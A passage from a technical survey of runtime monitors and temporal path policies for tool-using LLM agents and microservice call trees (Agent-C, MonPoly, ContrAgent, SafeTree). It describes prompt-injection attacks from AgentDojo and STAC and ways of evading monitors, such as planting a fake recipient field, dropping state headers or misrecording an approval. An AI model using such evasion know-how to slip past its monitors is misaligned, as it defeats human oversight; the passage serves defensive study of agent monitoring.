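The monitors described so far follow a single execution of a process, called an instance. *Run-Time Monitoring of Instances and Classes of Web Service Composition* (Barbon, Traverso, Pistore and Trainotti, 2006) added class monitors, which report aggregated information about all the instances of a process. Their language covers true-or-false, statistical and timing properties, and their tool translates each monitor into a Java program. *Dynamo + Astro*, by Baresi, Guinea and colleagues, later combined the two groups' approaches.

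Some policies for agents need both an instance monitor and a class monitor. If a company lets each run send at most ten customer records to a supplier, an instance monitor can enforce that limit, but 500 runs could still send 5,000 records. A class monitor would show the total. To stop the next transfer, it would also have to pass the total to the current run's monitor before that run sends anything. This would work much like the shared state Σ of Kaptein and colleagues.

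### Constraints instead of a workflow

Singh (2003), in *Distributed Enactment of Multiagent Workflows*, considered BPEL's fixed orderings and central engine too rigid for services that act independently. Singh proposed stating only the constraints between events and letting the services do anything that satisfied them. Singh called the program that represented each service an agent, though it contained no language model.

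One of Singh's standard constraints is that if two events both happen, they happen in a given order. Applied to the payment run, it could require any email to the supplier to come before any read of customer data:

```
(the email never happens)  or  (the read never happens)  or  (the email, then the read)
```

Singh's method compiles this into a guard on each event, a condition that must be true before the event may happen:

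```
email:   no read has happened yet
read:    the email has been sent, or it is certain that it never will be
```

The guard on the read is stricter than a past-time monitor, which would allow the read and then refuse the email. Under Singh's guards, the read waits until the agent has sent the email or given it up, so the agent can't reach a point where it still needs to send the email but is no longer allowed to. This delays the read, possibly for a long time.

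The events notify each other and each guard changes as the notices arrive, so no central engine is needed. Singh proves that the guards permit exactly the runs that satisfy the constraints. Applying the guards is harder, since two events may each wait for the other. Singh's heuristics handle many of these cases but are not guaranteed to resolve them all.

Singh's method also depends on how much control the coordinator has over an event. The coordinator may be able to delay or cancel a service's action, only delay it, or do neither. For example, a rule might require approval before an email is sent. If the coordinator can neither delay nor cancel the email, the method reduces the rule to "false", meaning the coordinator cannot guarantee it. If the coordinator can delay the email but not cancel it, it can enforce the rule only by preventing a refusal while the email is pending. The harness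 therefore has to be able to cancel the email, because an approval step is of little use if nobody can refuse.

Singh's constraints suit agents better than a BPEL workflow does, because they leave the order of the other steps open. However, whoever writes the constraints has to name the events in advance, and each event can happen only once in a run. A tool that an agent calls 30 times would need 30 separate events.

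### Replacing the workflow with an agent

Assume-and-check transfers well from web services to agents when an agent has a stated contract and a monitor can observe whether the agent keeps it. For example, a contract might require a reviewer to report within ten minutes and to name an existing file in every finding. This contract remains valid if the company switches to another model or supplier. A requirement that the reviewer find every serious fault is much harder to check, because nothing in the report shows what the reviewer missed.

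A monitor's position also affects what it can observe. The Milan monitors can observe the messages between a process and its partners, but not what a partner does internally. In the payment run, a monitor between the main agent and the reviewer would miss verifier 2's database query, so the company would have to monitor the sub-agents' calls too.

The fixed workflow does not transfer to agents. Dynamo attaches each rule to a particular step, such as the one that fetches the map, but a rule for an agent has to apply to a tool or a type of event wherever it occurs. The proof before deployment does not transfer either, which is a bigger loss. According to S-Cube, a European research network, the proof requires an implementation that can be translated into a system of states and transitions.

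If an agent replaced the TeleAssistance workflow, a patient could press the button three times and still stay at home because the agent had sent only two alarms, even though the squad had kept its side of the contract. A model checker that allowed the agent to make any call in any order would find this run and show that the promise could be broken. The designers could restore the proof by having ordinary code, rather than the agent, send an alarm at every press. Otherwise they could only monitor the promise, and the monitor would report a violation after the day had passed.

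Workflows generated by software can also be checked. Pistore and Traverso, in *Assumption-Based Composition and Monitoring of Web Services*, generate a BPEL process automatically from a set of services and a requirement, then monitor the assumptions about those services. The scripts that a model writes for Claude Code's dynamic workflows are likewise complete before they run. A company could try to check such a script in advance by treating each sub-agent as a partner with a contract. The proof would have to hold for any number of sub-agents up to the limit, and it would not cover the order in which each sub-agent calls its tools.

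## Temporal rules over one agent's tool calls

The order in which one agent calls its tools is the simplest history a path policy can refer to. Tool calls are also well suited to monitoring because the harness already has to read each call's name and arguments before running it.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call against temporal rules before the harness runs it. One of their examples is a customer service agent for an online shop, which must identify the customer before looking up an order. In slightly shortened form, the rule is:

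```
before( get_order_details(order_id = o),  true,
        f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
        output(f) == state(order_belongs_to(o)) )
```

Before the agent looks up an order *o*, a call must have found a user by email, and that user must own *o*. A rule that checked only tool names would let a customer identify themselves and then read someone else's order. The `state` part reads a fact from the shop's database through a function that the tool's developer supplies.

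The language has five predicates, which authors can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls *P*, it has called *Q* earlier |
| After | If the agent calls *P*, it calls *Q* later |
| Seq | The agent calls *P* and later calls *Q* |
| Forall | Every call to *P* meets a condition |
| Exists | Some call to *P* meets a condition |

With an open-weight model, the check works like this:

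1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments one by one. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the database facts that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into a formula of first-order logic. Z3, an automatic solver, then looks for some way to continue and end the run that satisfies every rule.
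4. If Z3 finds one, the harness carries out the call. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model writes another.

Step 3 tests for a bad prefix, which no algorithm can do for every first-order rule. Agent-C runs Z3 for up to two minutes and discards the call unless Z3 finds a continuation that satisfies the rule. A timeout can therefore block a harmless call, but it won't let a forbidden one through.

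Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities that step 4 needs, so with their models Agent-C checks each call once it is complete and prompts the model again if the call fails. After a set number of failures, Agent-C returns an error message to the agent.

Agent-C gives a weaker guarantee for "after" rules. It can't block a call under these rules while the required call may still come, so it checks them when the agent tries to finish. If a required call is missing, the run ends in an error state, and the proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

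Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table, each cell gives the result without Agent-C and then with it:

| Model | Tasks | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
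| | airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| | airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| | airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, so the last column is more informative. Blocking calls did not reduce the number of tasks completed within the policy, and helped the weakest model most. Part of the gain may come from tasks that the unrestricted agent also completed but by breaking the policy, which Kamath and colleagues count as failures. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, an older rule system called AgentSpec completed more tasks than Agent-C (38.7%), although its agent followed the policy in only 79.3% of runs.

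The difference was larger when the customer was hostile. In 17 retail tasks written to test this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

These guarantees apply to the formal rules, which may be looser than the policy they translate. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a run can satisfy the rule but still break the policy.

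### Adding time windows

An Agent-C predicate relates at most two calls. The rule that no agent has read customer data since a person approved the email relates three calls, so it has no direct counterpart in Agent-C. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express it because it has variables and time limits. With time in minutes, *p since[0,30] q* means that *q* held at some event at most 30 minutes ago and *p* has held at every event after that.

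Users of the MFOTL monitor MonPoly often write the formula for a violation, and MonPoly reports each event at which the formula is true, along with the data values that make it true. A stricter version of the email rule could be:

```
send_email(r) AND NOT ( (NOT read_customer()) SINCE[0,30] approve(r) )
```

This flags an email to recipient *r* unless a person approved an email to *r* in the last 30 minutes and the agent has read no customer data since. A monitor can check it by keeping a table of valid approvals, which it empties whenever the agent reads customer data:

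| Minute | Event | Valid approvals | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve("supplier") | supplier | |
| 5 | send_email("auditor") | supplier | violation |
| 10 | send_email("supplier") | supplier | allowed |
| 20 | read_customer() | none | |
| 25 | send_email("supplier") | none | violation |

The approval does not cover the email at minute 5, because it goes to someone the approval did not name, or the email at minute 25, because it comes after a read. Without the read, the approval would have covered emails to the supplier until minute 30.

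MonPoly would reject the formula "NOT approve(r)" on its own, because infinitely many recipients make it true. The full rule avoids this problem because `send_email(r)` limits the check to one recipient.

### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tests how well MFOTL rules detect attacks in recordings of agent runs published by other researchers. Most of the recordings came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo hides instructions in text that an agent reads during a task, such as an email. STAC consists of chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful step. No agent ran during the study, so it shows which runs a rule would have flagged, but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked.

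The main test used five general rules, each of which flags one category of risky action if no approval came earlier. The categories are deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out and operating a device. A script sorted tools into these categories by keywords in their names.

| Recordings | Flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
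| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

Three monitors flagged the same number of chains on STAC: MonPoly, its formally verified version, and an independent tool called DejaVu.

A monitor that stopped 29% of harmless runs would be unusable for most companies. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor stopped 79.2% of them, because banking agents are meant to make payments.

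The temporal part of the rules added almost nothing to these results. No AgentDojo run contained an approval, so a plain list of risky tools would have flagged the same runs. AgentDojo gives the agent only one user message, so nobody has a chance to approve anything after that. STAC has several user messages per run, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. Kekatos and colleagues found permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policy requires it. Approvals can therefore be recorded, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

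None of the attack recordings had timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time windows only on logs they wrote themselves. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the owner's consent but flagged the same export made after 48 hours, because consent expired after 24 hours.

Rules about provenance, the earlier events that may have influenced an action, did better. For example, an agent might read the inbox, list past transactions and send money in both a harmless run and an attack. The payee appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but in the attack the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee never appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut the number of flagged harmless runs from 11 to 6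 out of 25, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample is small, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the new rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged and flagged no additional ones.

An attacker can exploit such a rule. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, listing the attacker's account in the format of a recipient field. The rule then accepted 94% of the payments it had flagged. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if one of the agent's own lookups had returned it. The stricter rule accepted none of the planted accounts. It gave the same results as the first rule on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the difference. The stricter rule does not help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. It also needs a trace that links each result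 to its request, and the recordings contain little information about which sources to trust. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including its time, its source and the identifier of any approval.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, replayed AgentDojo with a different provenance rule. Their system, ContrAgent, treats any value that appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message as untrusted. It blocks an action with side effects if the target is untrusted and is not one the task legitimately needs. Across 22 models, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, ContrAgent took the legitimate targets partly from AgentDojo's own solutions, and a company has no such solutions for a new request. Of the remaining attacks, 82% involved no malicious tool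 call. For example, some only got the agent to say something in its reply.

Xiao and colleagues also ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with explicit procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of forbidden requests that the system correctly blocked rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell from 91% to 90%. SOPBench's procedures depend mostly on which tools the agent has called and whether the calls succeeded, which a monitor can read directly from the trace.

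### Labelling events with a language model

Some rules refer to events that don't correspond to a tool call, such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label such events and a temporal monitor to check their order. At each step, the model answers narrow questions, such as whether the current action delivers package 3. The monitor then rewrites the LTL formula as what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, "eventually pick something up, and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" after the pickup.

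An alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods on logs from a delivery planning problem, a cooking game and simulated science experiments. Small labelling models combined with the monitor did better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that their difficulty was keeping track of order over many steps.

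Tests on artificial logs with simple, unambiguous events supported this explanation. Smaller models began to make mistakes when two related events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled long gaps under a simple rule but became less accurate under a complicated one.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may judge better. Alamdari and colleagues also used their own monitor, given perfect labels, to produce the correct answers, so the comparison measures the effect of labelling errors but not whether the formulas captured what the rules meant.

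The same monitor can help to prevent violations. Before each action, Alamdari and colleagues sampled several possible continuations of the run, up to three steps ahead, and counted how many broke a rule. If the share was too high, the system intervened in one of three ways:

- It generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the unsatisfied part of the rule to the prompt.
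- It took the action from a copy of the model that had instructions only to follow the rules.

For every model in every environment, at least one of these lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The best choice varied, so a company would have to test them on its own agent. The sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment, so they could miss a violation that depends on what a tool returns, such as an injected instruction in an email the agent has not opened.

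*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) takes another approach to prediction. It estimates from past events how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and a model checker then calculates the probability of success or failure. It is a proof of concept without measured results, and developers have to define the states by hand.

### When the labels are wrong

A monitor that applies its formula correctly can still give the wrong verdict if an event is mislabeled. Kekatos and colleagues found such an error in their own keyword list, where "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched the end of "slack". Inviting a user to Slack therefore counted as an approval, which kept every later rule in that run from firing. Correcting the match raised detection in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

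Language models avoid this kind of mistake but make others. In the tests by Alamdari and colleagues, most labelling models were right 98% or 99% of the time in the cooking game and the science experiments, but only 77% to 79% of the time on deliveries, where a larger model hardly helped. Even high accuracy may not be enough for a long run. If each of 100 labels is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

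Some labeling errors also have lasting effects. For example, one event wrongly labeled as an approval permanently satisfies the rule "no send until approval", so the monitor no longer checks later sends against it. Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem by restarting the monitor after each final verdict, but their proof that the verdicts are correct still assumes error-free labels.

Agent-C mostly avoids interpretation because its rules refer to tool names, arguments and database facts. But τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before some actions, and customers confirm in ordinary language. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the confirmation in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it can record a confirmation and satisfy the rule.

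ContrAgent uses only fixed tests, such as whether a tool ran or whether a text matches a pattern. How much such tests can detect depends heavily on how the rules are written. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records. ContrAgent, with rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks, flagged 87.0%. Kekatos and colleagues interpret their low figure as a limit of any monitor that ignores the meaning of text. The ContrAgent result suggests that better rules can detect much of what the general rules missed, although rules written for one benchmark may work less well elsewhere.

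A company can avoid labelling approvals by having a person click a button outside the agent's control. The button records the recipient and the exact message, so there is no text to interpret. There is no such solution for determining whether an email contains customer data. ContrAgent matches copied values but does not follow information that a model has reworded, such as the summaries in the payment run.

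### Two agents in one log

Rules about the order of events can also cover several agents if they take turns. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a test of such rules on a demonstration system with a weather agent, a greeting agent and a farewell agent. One rule requires that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next two events must be a call to `say_hello` and then a transfer back. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles broke none of the rules. With a much smaller model in two of the roles, the rules caught occasional mistakes.

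If the weather agent kept working during the greeting, its call to `get_weather` could occur between the two expected events. The monitor would then report a violation even though both agents had behaved correctly. Checking the greeting agent's events separately would fix this, but it would not work for a rule that connects two agents.

Suppose that after the payment review, the main agent starts a tester and a deployer at the same time to handle a repaired version, v2. The company requires a version to pass its tests before anyone deploys it, so the formula for a violation is `deploy(v) AND NOT ONCE tests_passed(v)`. Both agents send their events to a shared log, but the deployer runs on another machine and its record arrives a few seconds late:

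```
What happened                          Merged log
12:00:01  deployer: deploy(v2)         tester:   tests_passed(v2)
12:00:03  tester: tests_passed(v2)     deployer: deploy(v2)
```

A monitor that reads the merged log reports no violation, even though the deployer released the code before it passed its tests. Sorting the events by timestamp would correct the order if the two machines' clocks agreed.

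The monitor can also miss a fault when the log's order is correct. If the tests had passed at 12:00:00, an accurate log would satisfy the formula, but the deployer would still have received no message from the tester and would have released v2 even if the tests had failed. To catch this, the monitor has to check causal order, meaning whether a chain of messages led from the passed tests to the deployment.

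## Policies over the call trees of microservices

If every caller waits for an answer before doing anything else, a run's calls happen in one definite order and form a tree. Many large web applications work roughly like this. They consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call each other over a network, so one click can set off calls through many services. The calls a service makes can depend on its data and the answers it gets, so one kind of request can produce many different trees.

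Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2025), in *SafeTree*, present a language for rules about these trees and a monitor that checks each request against them.

### Rules that cover a single hop

SafeTree's main example is a hospital application. A request for a medical test produces this tree:

```
Frontend
└─ Test
    ├─ De-identify    (removes personal details from the record)
    └─ Lab            (sends the record to an outside laboratory)
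```

US health privacy rules require the hospital to remove unnecessary personal details, so its compliance team wants Test to call De-identify before Lab. The team often has no access to the services' code, which other teams write and change, so it has to work with the traffic between the services.

A service mesh such as Istio puts a proxy, or sidecar, next to each service, and all of the service's requests and responses pass through the proxy. Companies use these proxies for jobs such as load balancing and rate limiting, according to APNIC's *Beeline* (2026). A proxy can also refuse a request, for example because of its sender or one of its headers, the labelled fields that accompany a web request.

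The usual mesh rules are single-hop, meaning they state which service may call which other service. Such a rule is a component policy. It can allow Test to call Lab or forbid the call, but it cannot allow the call only after De-identify has run. The hospital needs a path policy to impose that condition.

Security levels do not solve the problem either. Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2023), in *Expressive Policies For Microservice Networks*, show this with a photo application in which a request must go from Init to Auth, then to Fetch, then to Auth again for a second check. Suppose each service has a level, and information may flow only to a service at the same level or a higher one:

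```
Init to Auth:     Init ≤ Auth
Auth to Fetch:    Auth ≤ Fetch
Fetch to Auth:    Fetch ≤ Auth

therefore Auth = Fetch, and Init ≤ Fetch
```

These levels let a request go straight from Init to Fetch, skipping the first check. Levels can restrict where information goes, but they cannot enforce the order of the steps it takes to get there.

### From a tree to a nested word

Another function of the hospital application charges a patient for two bills. For each bill, the Payment service calls Database, which calls EventLog to record the access. Writing down every call and return in order gives this sequence:

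```
 1  call Payment
 2      call Database
 3          call EventLog
 4          return EventLog
 5      return Database
 6      call Database
 7          call EventLog
 8          return EventLog
 9      return Database
10  return Payment

matching pairs: (1,10) (2,5) (3,4) (6,9) (7,8)
```

Alur and Madhusudan (2006), in *Adding Nesting Structure to Words*, call a sequence of events with matched call and return pairs a nested word. Each return comes after its call, and no event belongs to two pairs. One pair may lie inside another or follow it, but pairs may not cross. The nested word contains the same information as the call tree, and a monitor can read it one event at a time.

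A finite automaton, like the earlier monitor for approvals, cannot match calls to returns at every depth, because its states are its only memory. Suppose an automaton with ten states reads ten nested calls. It passes through eleven depths, counting depth zero, so it must be in the same state at two of them, say three and seven. If it accepts three returns after three calls, it will also accept three returns after seven calls, although four calls are still open. If depth were limited, a finite automaton could have a separate state for every possible set of open calls, but the number of states would grow quickly with the limit.

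### An automaton with a stack

A visibly pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored symbol is accessible. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and one or more accepting states, and two transition functions:

```
on a call:      (state, call)                    →  (new state, symbol to push)
on a return:    (state, return, popped symbol)   →  new state
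```

A visibly pushdown automaton pushes one symbol at every call and pops one at every return, so it always pops the symbol it pushed at the matching call. It is called "visibly" pushdown because the event alone determines whether it pushes or pops.

Because of this restriction, an algorithm can decide whether one visibly pushdown automaton accepts everything that another accepts. No algorithm can decide this in general for ordinary pushdown automata, which can choose when to use their stacks. Combining two visibly pushdown automata with "and" or "or", or negating one, gives another visibly pushdown automaton. A company could therefore check whether its existing policies already imply a new one.

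Here is a small automaton for the rule that Database must call EventLog whenever Payment calls it. Any event the table does not list leads to a permanent "rejected" state.

| Event | Current state | Stack | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| call Payment | start | push "start" | payment |
| call Database | payment | push "payment" | database |
| call EventLog | database or logged | push "logged" | log |
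| return EventLog | log | pop "logged" | logged |
| return Database | logged | pop "payment" | payment |
| return Payment | payment | pop "start" | start |

On the request with two bills, it runs as follows, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Event | State afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call Payment | payment | start |
| 2 call Database | database | start, payment |
| 3 call EventLog | log | start, payment, logged |
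| 4 return EventLog | logged | start, payment |
| 5 return Database | payment | start |
| 6 call Database | database | start, payment |
| 7 call EventLog | log | start, payment, logged |
| 8 return EventLog | logged | start, payment |
| 9 return Database | payment | start |
| 10 return Payment | start | empty |

The automaton accepts the request because the run ends in "start", the only accepting state. If Database had returned without making the second call to EventLog, the automaton would have been in the state "database" and would have rejected the request. By then Database might already have changed the patient's payment details, so a monitor could hold back the response but could not prevent the unlogged change.

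### Writing a policy and translating it

Few people would want to write such automata by hand. SafeTree generates them from policies that use regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences. In these patterns, `!Lab` means any service except Lab, `*` means any number of repetitions, `+` means "or", and `_` stands for any sequence of calls. SafeTree has four forms of policy, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

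| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `match A ⇒ all paths B` | Some path from the root matches *A*, and every path from the children of its last service down to a leaf matches *B* |
| `match A ⇒ every child p` | Some path matches *A*, and the subtree under each child of its last service satisfies policy *p* |
| `match A ⇒ children p then q` | Some path matches *A*, and its last service has a child whose subtree satisfies *p* and a later child whose subtree satisfies *q* |
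| `call-sequence B` | The calls, in the order in which they begin, match *B* |

Putting `start Payment :` in front of a policy applies it to every subtree that begins at Payment, apart from those inside another Payment call. The logging rule becomes:

```
start Payment : match Payment ⇒ all paths (Database EventLog _) + (!Database)*
```

Even if Database calls EventLog, a request breaks this rule if Database also calls another service, because the path to that service does not start with Database and EventLog.

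For the hospital's test requests, Grewal and colleagues use the third form, which requires a De-identify child and then a Lab child. However, that policy has a loophole. If Test sends the raw record to Lab, then calls De-identify, then calls Lab again, it does have a De-identify child followed by a Lab child, and the policy accepts the run. Grewal and colleagues also describe a stronger requirement, that Test calls Lab only once and calls De-identify first. As a call sequence, it can be written:

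```
start Test : call-sequence (!Lab)* De-identify (!Lab)* Lab (!Lab)*
```

The translation has three steps:

1. Turn the pattern into a finite automaton that reads only calls. It starts in "raw", and it accepts if it ends in "sent".

| State | After a call to De-identify | After a call to Lab | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw | clean | rejected | raw |
| clean | clean | sent | clean |
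| sent | sent | rejected | sent |

2. Add the stack. At each call, push the current state and then follow the table. At each return, pop a symbol and stay in the same state.
3. Limit the rule to Test. Outside any test request, the automaton is in the state "outside" and ignores calls to other services. A call to Test pushes "outside" and leads to "raw". When the matching return pops "outside", the automaton goes back to "outside" if its state is "sent", and otherwise rejects the run.

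This policy uses the stack only to recognise the end of the test request. The forms about paths and children use it more. For "all paths", the automaton follows the pattern down one branch and, at each return, restores the state from before the branch, so it checks every path separately. If a subtree fails under one path that matches *A*, the automaton searches for another matching path.

### Temporal logic with calls and returns

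Temporal logic can also express rules about nesting, but it needs extra operators. *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns* (Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, 2004) introduced CaRet, an extension of LTL. According to *POTL* (2019), CaRet has "abstract" operators that stay within one function and skip the calls nested in it, and "caller" operators that move up the chain of open calls. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Rosu, Chen and Ball, 2007) added calls and returns to past-time LTL, creating ptCaRet, and gave an algorithm that produces monitors for it.

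Using an abstract operator instead of an ordinary one can change the monitor's verdict. Suppose a person approves the email to the supplier before the main agent creates the reviewer. With the ordinary "since", the condition "no agent has read customer data since a person approved" is false when the main agent sends the email, because verifier 2 queried the database after the approval. The abstract "since" skips everything inside the finished call to the reviewer, so the condition is true and the monitor allows the email. The abstract version suits rules about one agent's own steps, such as "an agent that locks a file must unlock it before it returns".

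CaRet formulas can also refer to the future, so a monitor has to evaluate them on unfinished runs. In *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, Decker, Leucker and Thoma built monitors with four possible verdicts for this part of the logic. CaRet also lacks an operator that moves only downward in the tree, which rules about a single subtree need. *POTL* identifies this as CaRet's main weakness. SafeTree's policies often concern a single subtree, such as everything below Test.

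### Carrying the state in a header

No proxy can observe the whole tree. SafeTree avoids a central monitor by sending the automaton's current state in a request header. Each proxy has only the transitions for its own service. When a request or response passes through, the proxy reads the state, applies the transition and writes the new state into the header.

The stack does not have to travel. A response leaves through the same proxy that received the request, so the proxy can keep the pushed symbol in its memory until then. For a correct test request, the steps are:

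| Event | State in header before | Proxy's memory | State in header afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request reaches Test | outside | stores "outside" | raw |
| Request reaches De-identify | raw | stores "raw" | clean |
| De-identify responds | clean | removes "raw" | clean |
| Request reaches Lab | clean | stores "clean" | sent |
| Lab responds | sent | removes "clean" | sent |
| Test responds | sent | removes "outside" | outside |

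If Test called Lab first, the request would arrive with the state "raw", and Lab's proxy would change it to "rejected" before the Lab service received the record.

Grewal and colleagues prove that the proxies together reach the same result as a single central automaton. In their tests the header needed at most six bits, and monitoring added about a millisecond or less to a request in the two sample applications.

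### What the proxies depend on

A proxy can read the requests that enter and leave a service, but it cannot tell which incoming request caused which outgoing one. The service itself must therefore copy the header. Grewal and colleagues give the exact rules in the 2023 paper:

- A service's first outgoing call carries the header of the request that it is serving.
- Each later call carries the header from the response to the previous call.
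- The service's own response carries the header from the last response it received, or from its own request if it made no calls.

Grewal and colleagues consider this a standard requirement because developers already copy headers from incoming to outgoing requests to trace faults. But such copying would not be enough for the hospital rule. If Test copied the header of the request it received into its request to Lab, the state would still be "raw" after de-identification, and the monitor would reject a correct run.

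A faulty or malicious service could also get around the rule by dropping the header, which would erase the evidence of earlier calls. In the 2023 version, a request starts with an empty history, and the last service in a rule accepts a request with an empty history. In an agent system, the harness should copy the header, since a language model might omit it or follow an injected instruction to change it.

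SafeTree's prototype also logs violations only after the whole tree is complete, so it does not stop them. Grewal and colleagues say that an extended version could block some requests earlier. How early depends on the violation. Under the hospital rule, Lab's proxy could refuse a record that arrives too early, since no later call could repair the run. But if Test never calls Lab, the violation is certain only when Test responds.

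Another limit is that the automaton reads the names of services but not the arguments of calls. Test could de-identify one patient's record and send another's to the laboratory. Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2026), in *SafeNom*, extend the approach to compare values. A policy in this style for the hospital might be:

```
new r.  new c.
    call De-identify (r)    return De-identify (c)
    call Lab (c)            return Lab
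```

Here *r* is the original record and *c* is the result. The policy uses *c* twice, so Lab must receive exactly what De-identify returned. In SafeNom, a name introduced inside the scope of another must have a different value, so *c* must also differ from *r*. One policy covers every patient because the names are not tied to particular values.

The comparison shows only that De-identify changed the record, so a version that removed a comma but left the patient's name would pass. SafeNom also uses headers to carry the values it still needs to compare. Under this policy, the header would take the original record to Lab unless the monitor replaced it with a hash, a short code computed from the record. SafeNom still relies on services to copy headers, and its prototype logs violations instead of blocking them.

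### Which agent runs are trees

Delegation fits this model if the delegating agent waits for the result. Ordinary tool calls fit too, since the agent usually reads one result before it makes the next call. Suppose the reviewer in the payment run creates its verifiers one at a time. The company could then forbid any email after a database query:

```
start main_agent : call-sequence (!query_database)* (!send_email)*
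```

The pattern allows emails only before the first database query. When verifier 2 queries the database, the state changes to "read". The harness passes this state back to the reviewer with the verifier's answer, and then to the main agent, even if neither summary mentions customers. The main agent's request to send the email carries the state "read", so the monitor rejects it. An agent cannot evade this rule by rewording the data, but the rule also blocks emails that contain no customer data.

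Like LTL, SafeTree needs a fixed list of names. A policy can still cover agents created later if it refers to a kind of agent, such as "verifier", and the harness labels each new agent with its kind. Such a policy can forbid every agent below the reviewer from sending email, however many agents the run creates, but it cannot express the rule that a particular verifier must not check its own work.

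Parallel delegation breaks the nesting. If the reviewer starts both verifiers at once, the events may come in this order:

```
call verifier 1
call verifier 2
return verifier 1
return verifier 2
```

The two pairs cross, so this is not a nested word. Each verifier also gets its own copy of the header, which causes a related problem. Verifier 2 returns with the state "read" and verifier 1 returns with the old state. If verifier 1 finishes last and the reviewer keeps only the latest header, the record of the query is lost and the monitor allows the email. For this rule the harness could always keep "read", but there is no obvious way to merge two states of an arbitrary automaton. Grewal and colleagues leave asynchronous calls to future work, and Grewal's *Safe&lt;T&gt;* lists SafePar, a monitor for these calls, as still in preparation.

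Some rules still work when agents make calls in parallel, because they depend only on an agent's ancestors. The rule "nothing below the reviewer may send email", for example, only requires each copy of the header to record that the reviewer is among the callers. A proxy can then block the email immediately, without merging the copies. Such a rule could apply to Claude Code's parallel sub-agents or to a workflow that starts one auditor per file.

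The header does not record influence that does not pass through a call, such as the planted ticket in the ServiceNow test. A tree policy could still have stopped the ticket-categorising agent from recruiting, directly or through others, an agent that could change records, but it would also have done so when the request was legitimate. Messages between members of an agent team do not fit the header scheme either, since a message may have no matching return and its recipient may already be working for another caller.

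## Agents that decide from the messages they have received

Agents that work at the same time and send each other messages don't produce a single sequence of events or a tree. In ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for such agents, a programmer describes their whole exchange in one place. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present the framework's language and prove its guarantees in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A later extension lets each agent check a path policy using only information it has received in messages, without a central log.

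### One workflow, several programs

A ZipperGen workflow consists of messages, actions, branches and loops. An action may be a call to a model, a call to a tool or a step by a person, and ZipperGen makes no attempt to predict its result. Every branch and loop has an owner, the agent that decides which way the run goes. One of the paper's examples looks like this in simplified form:

```
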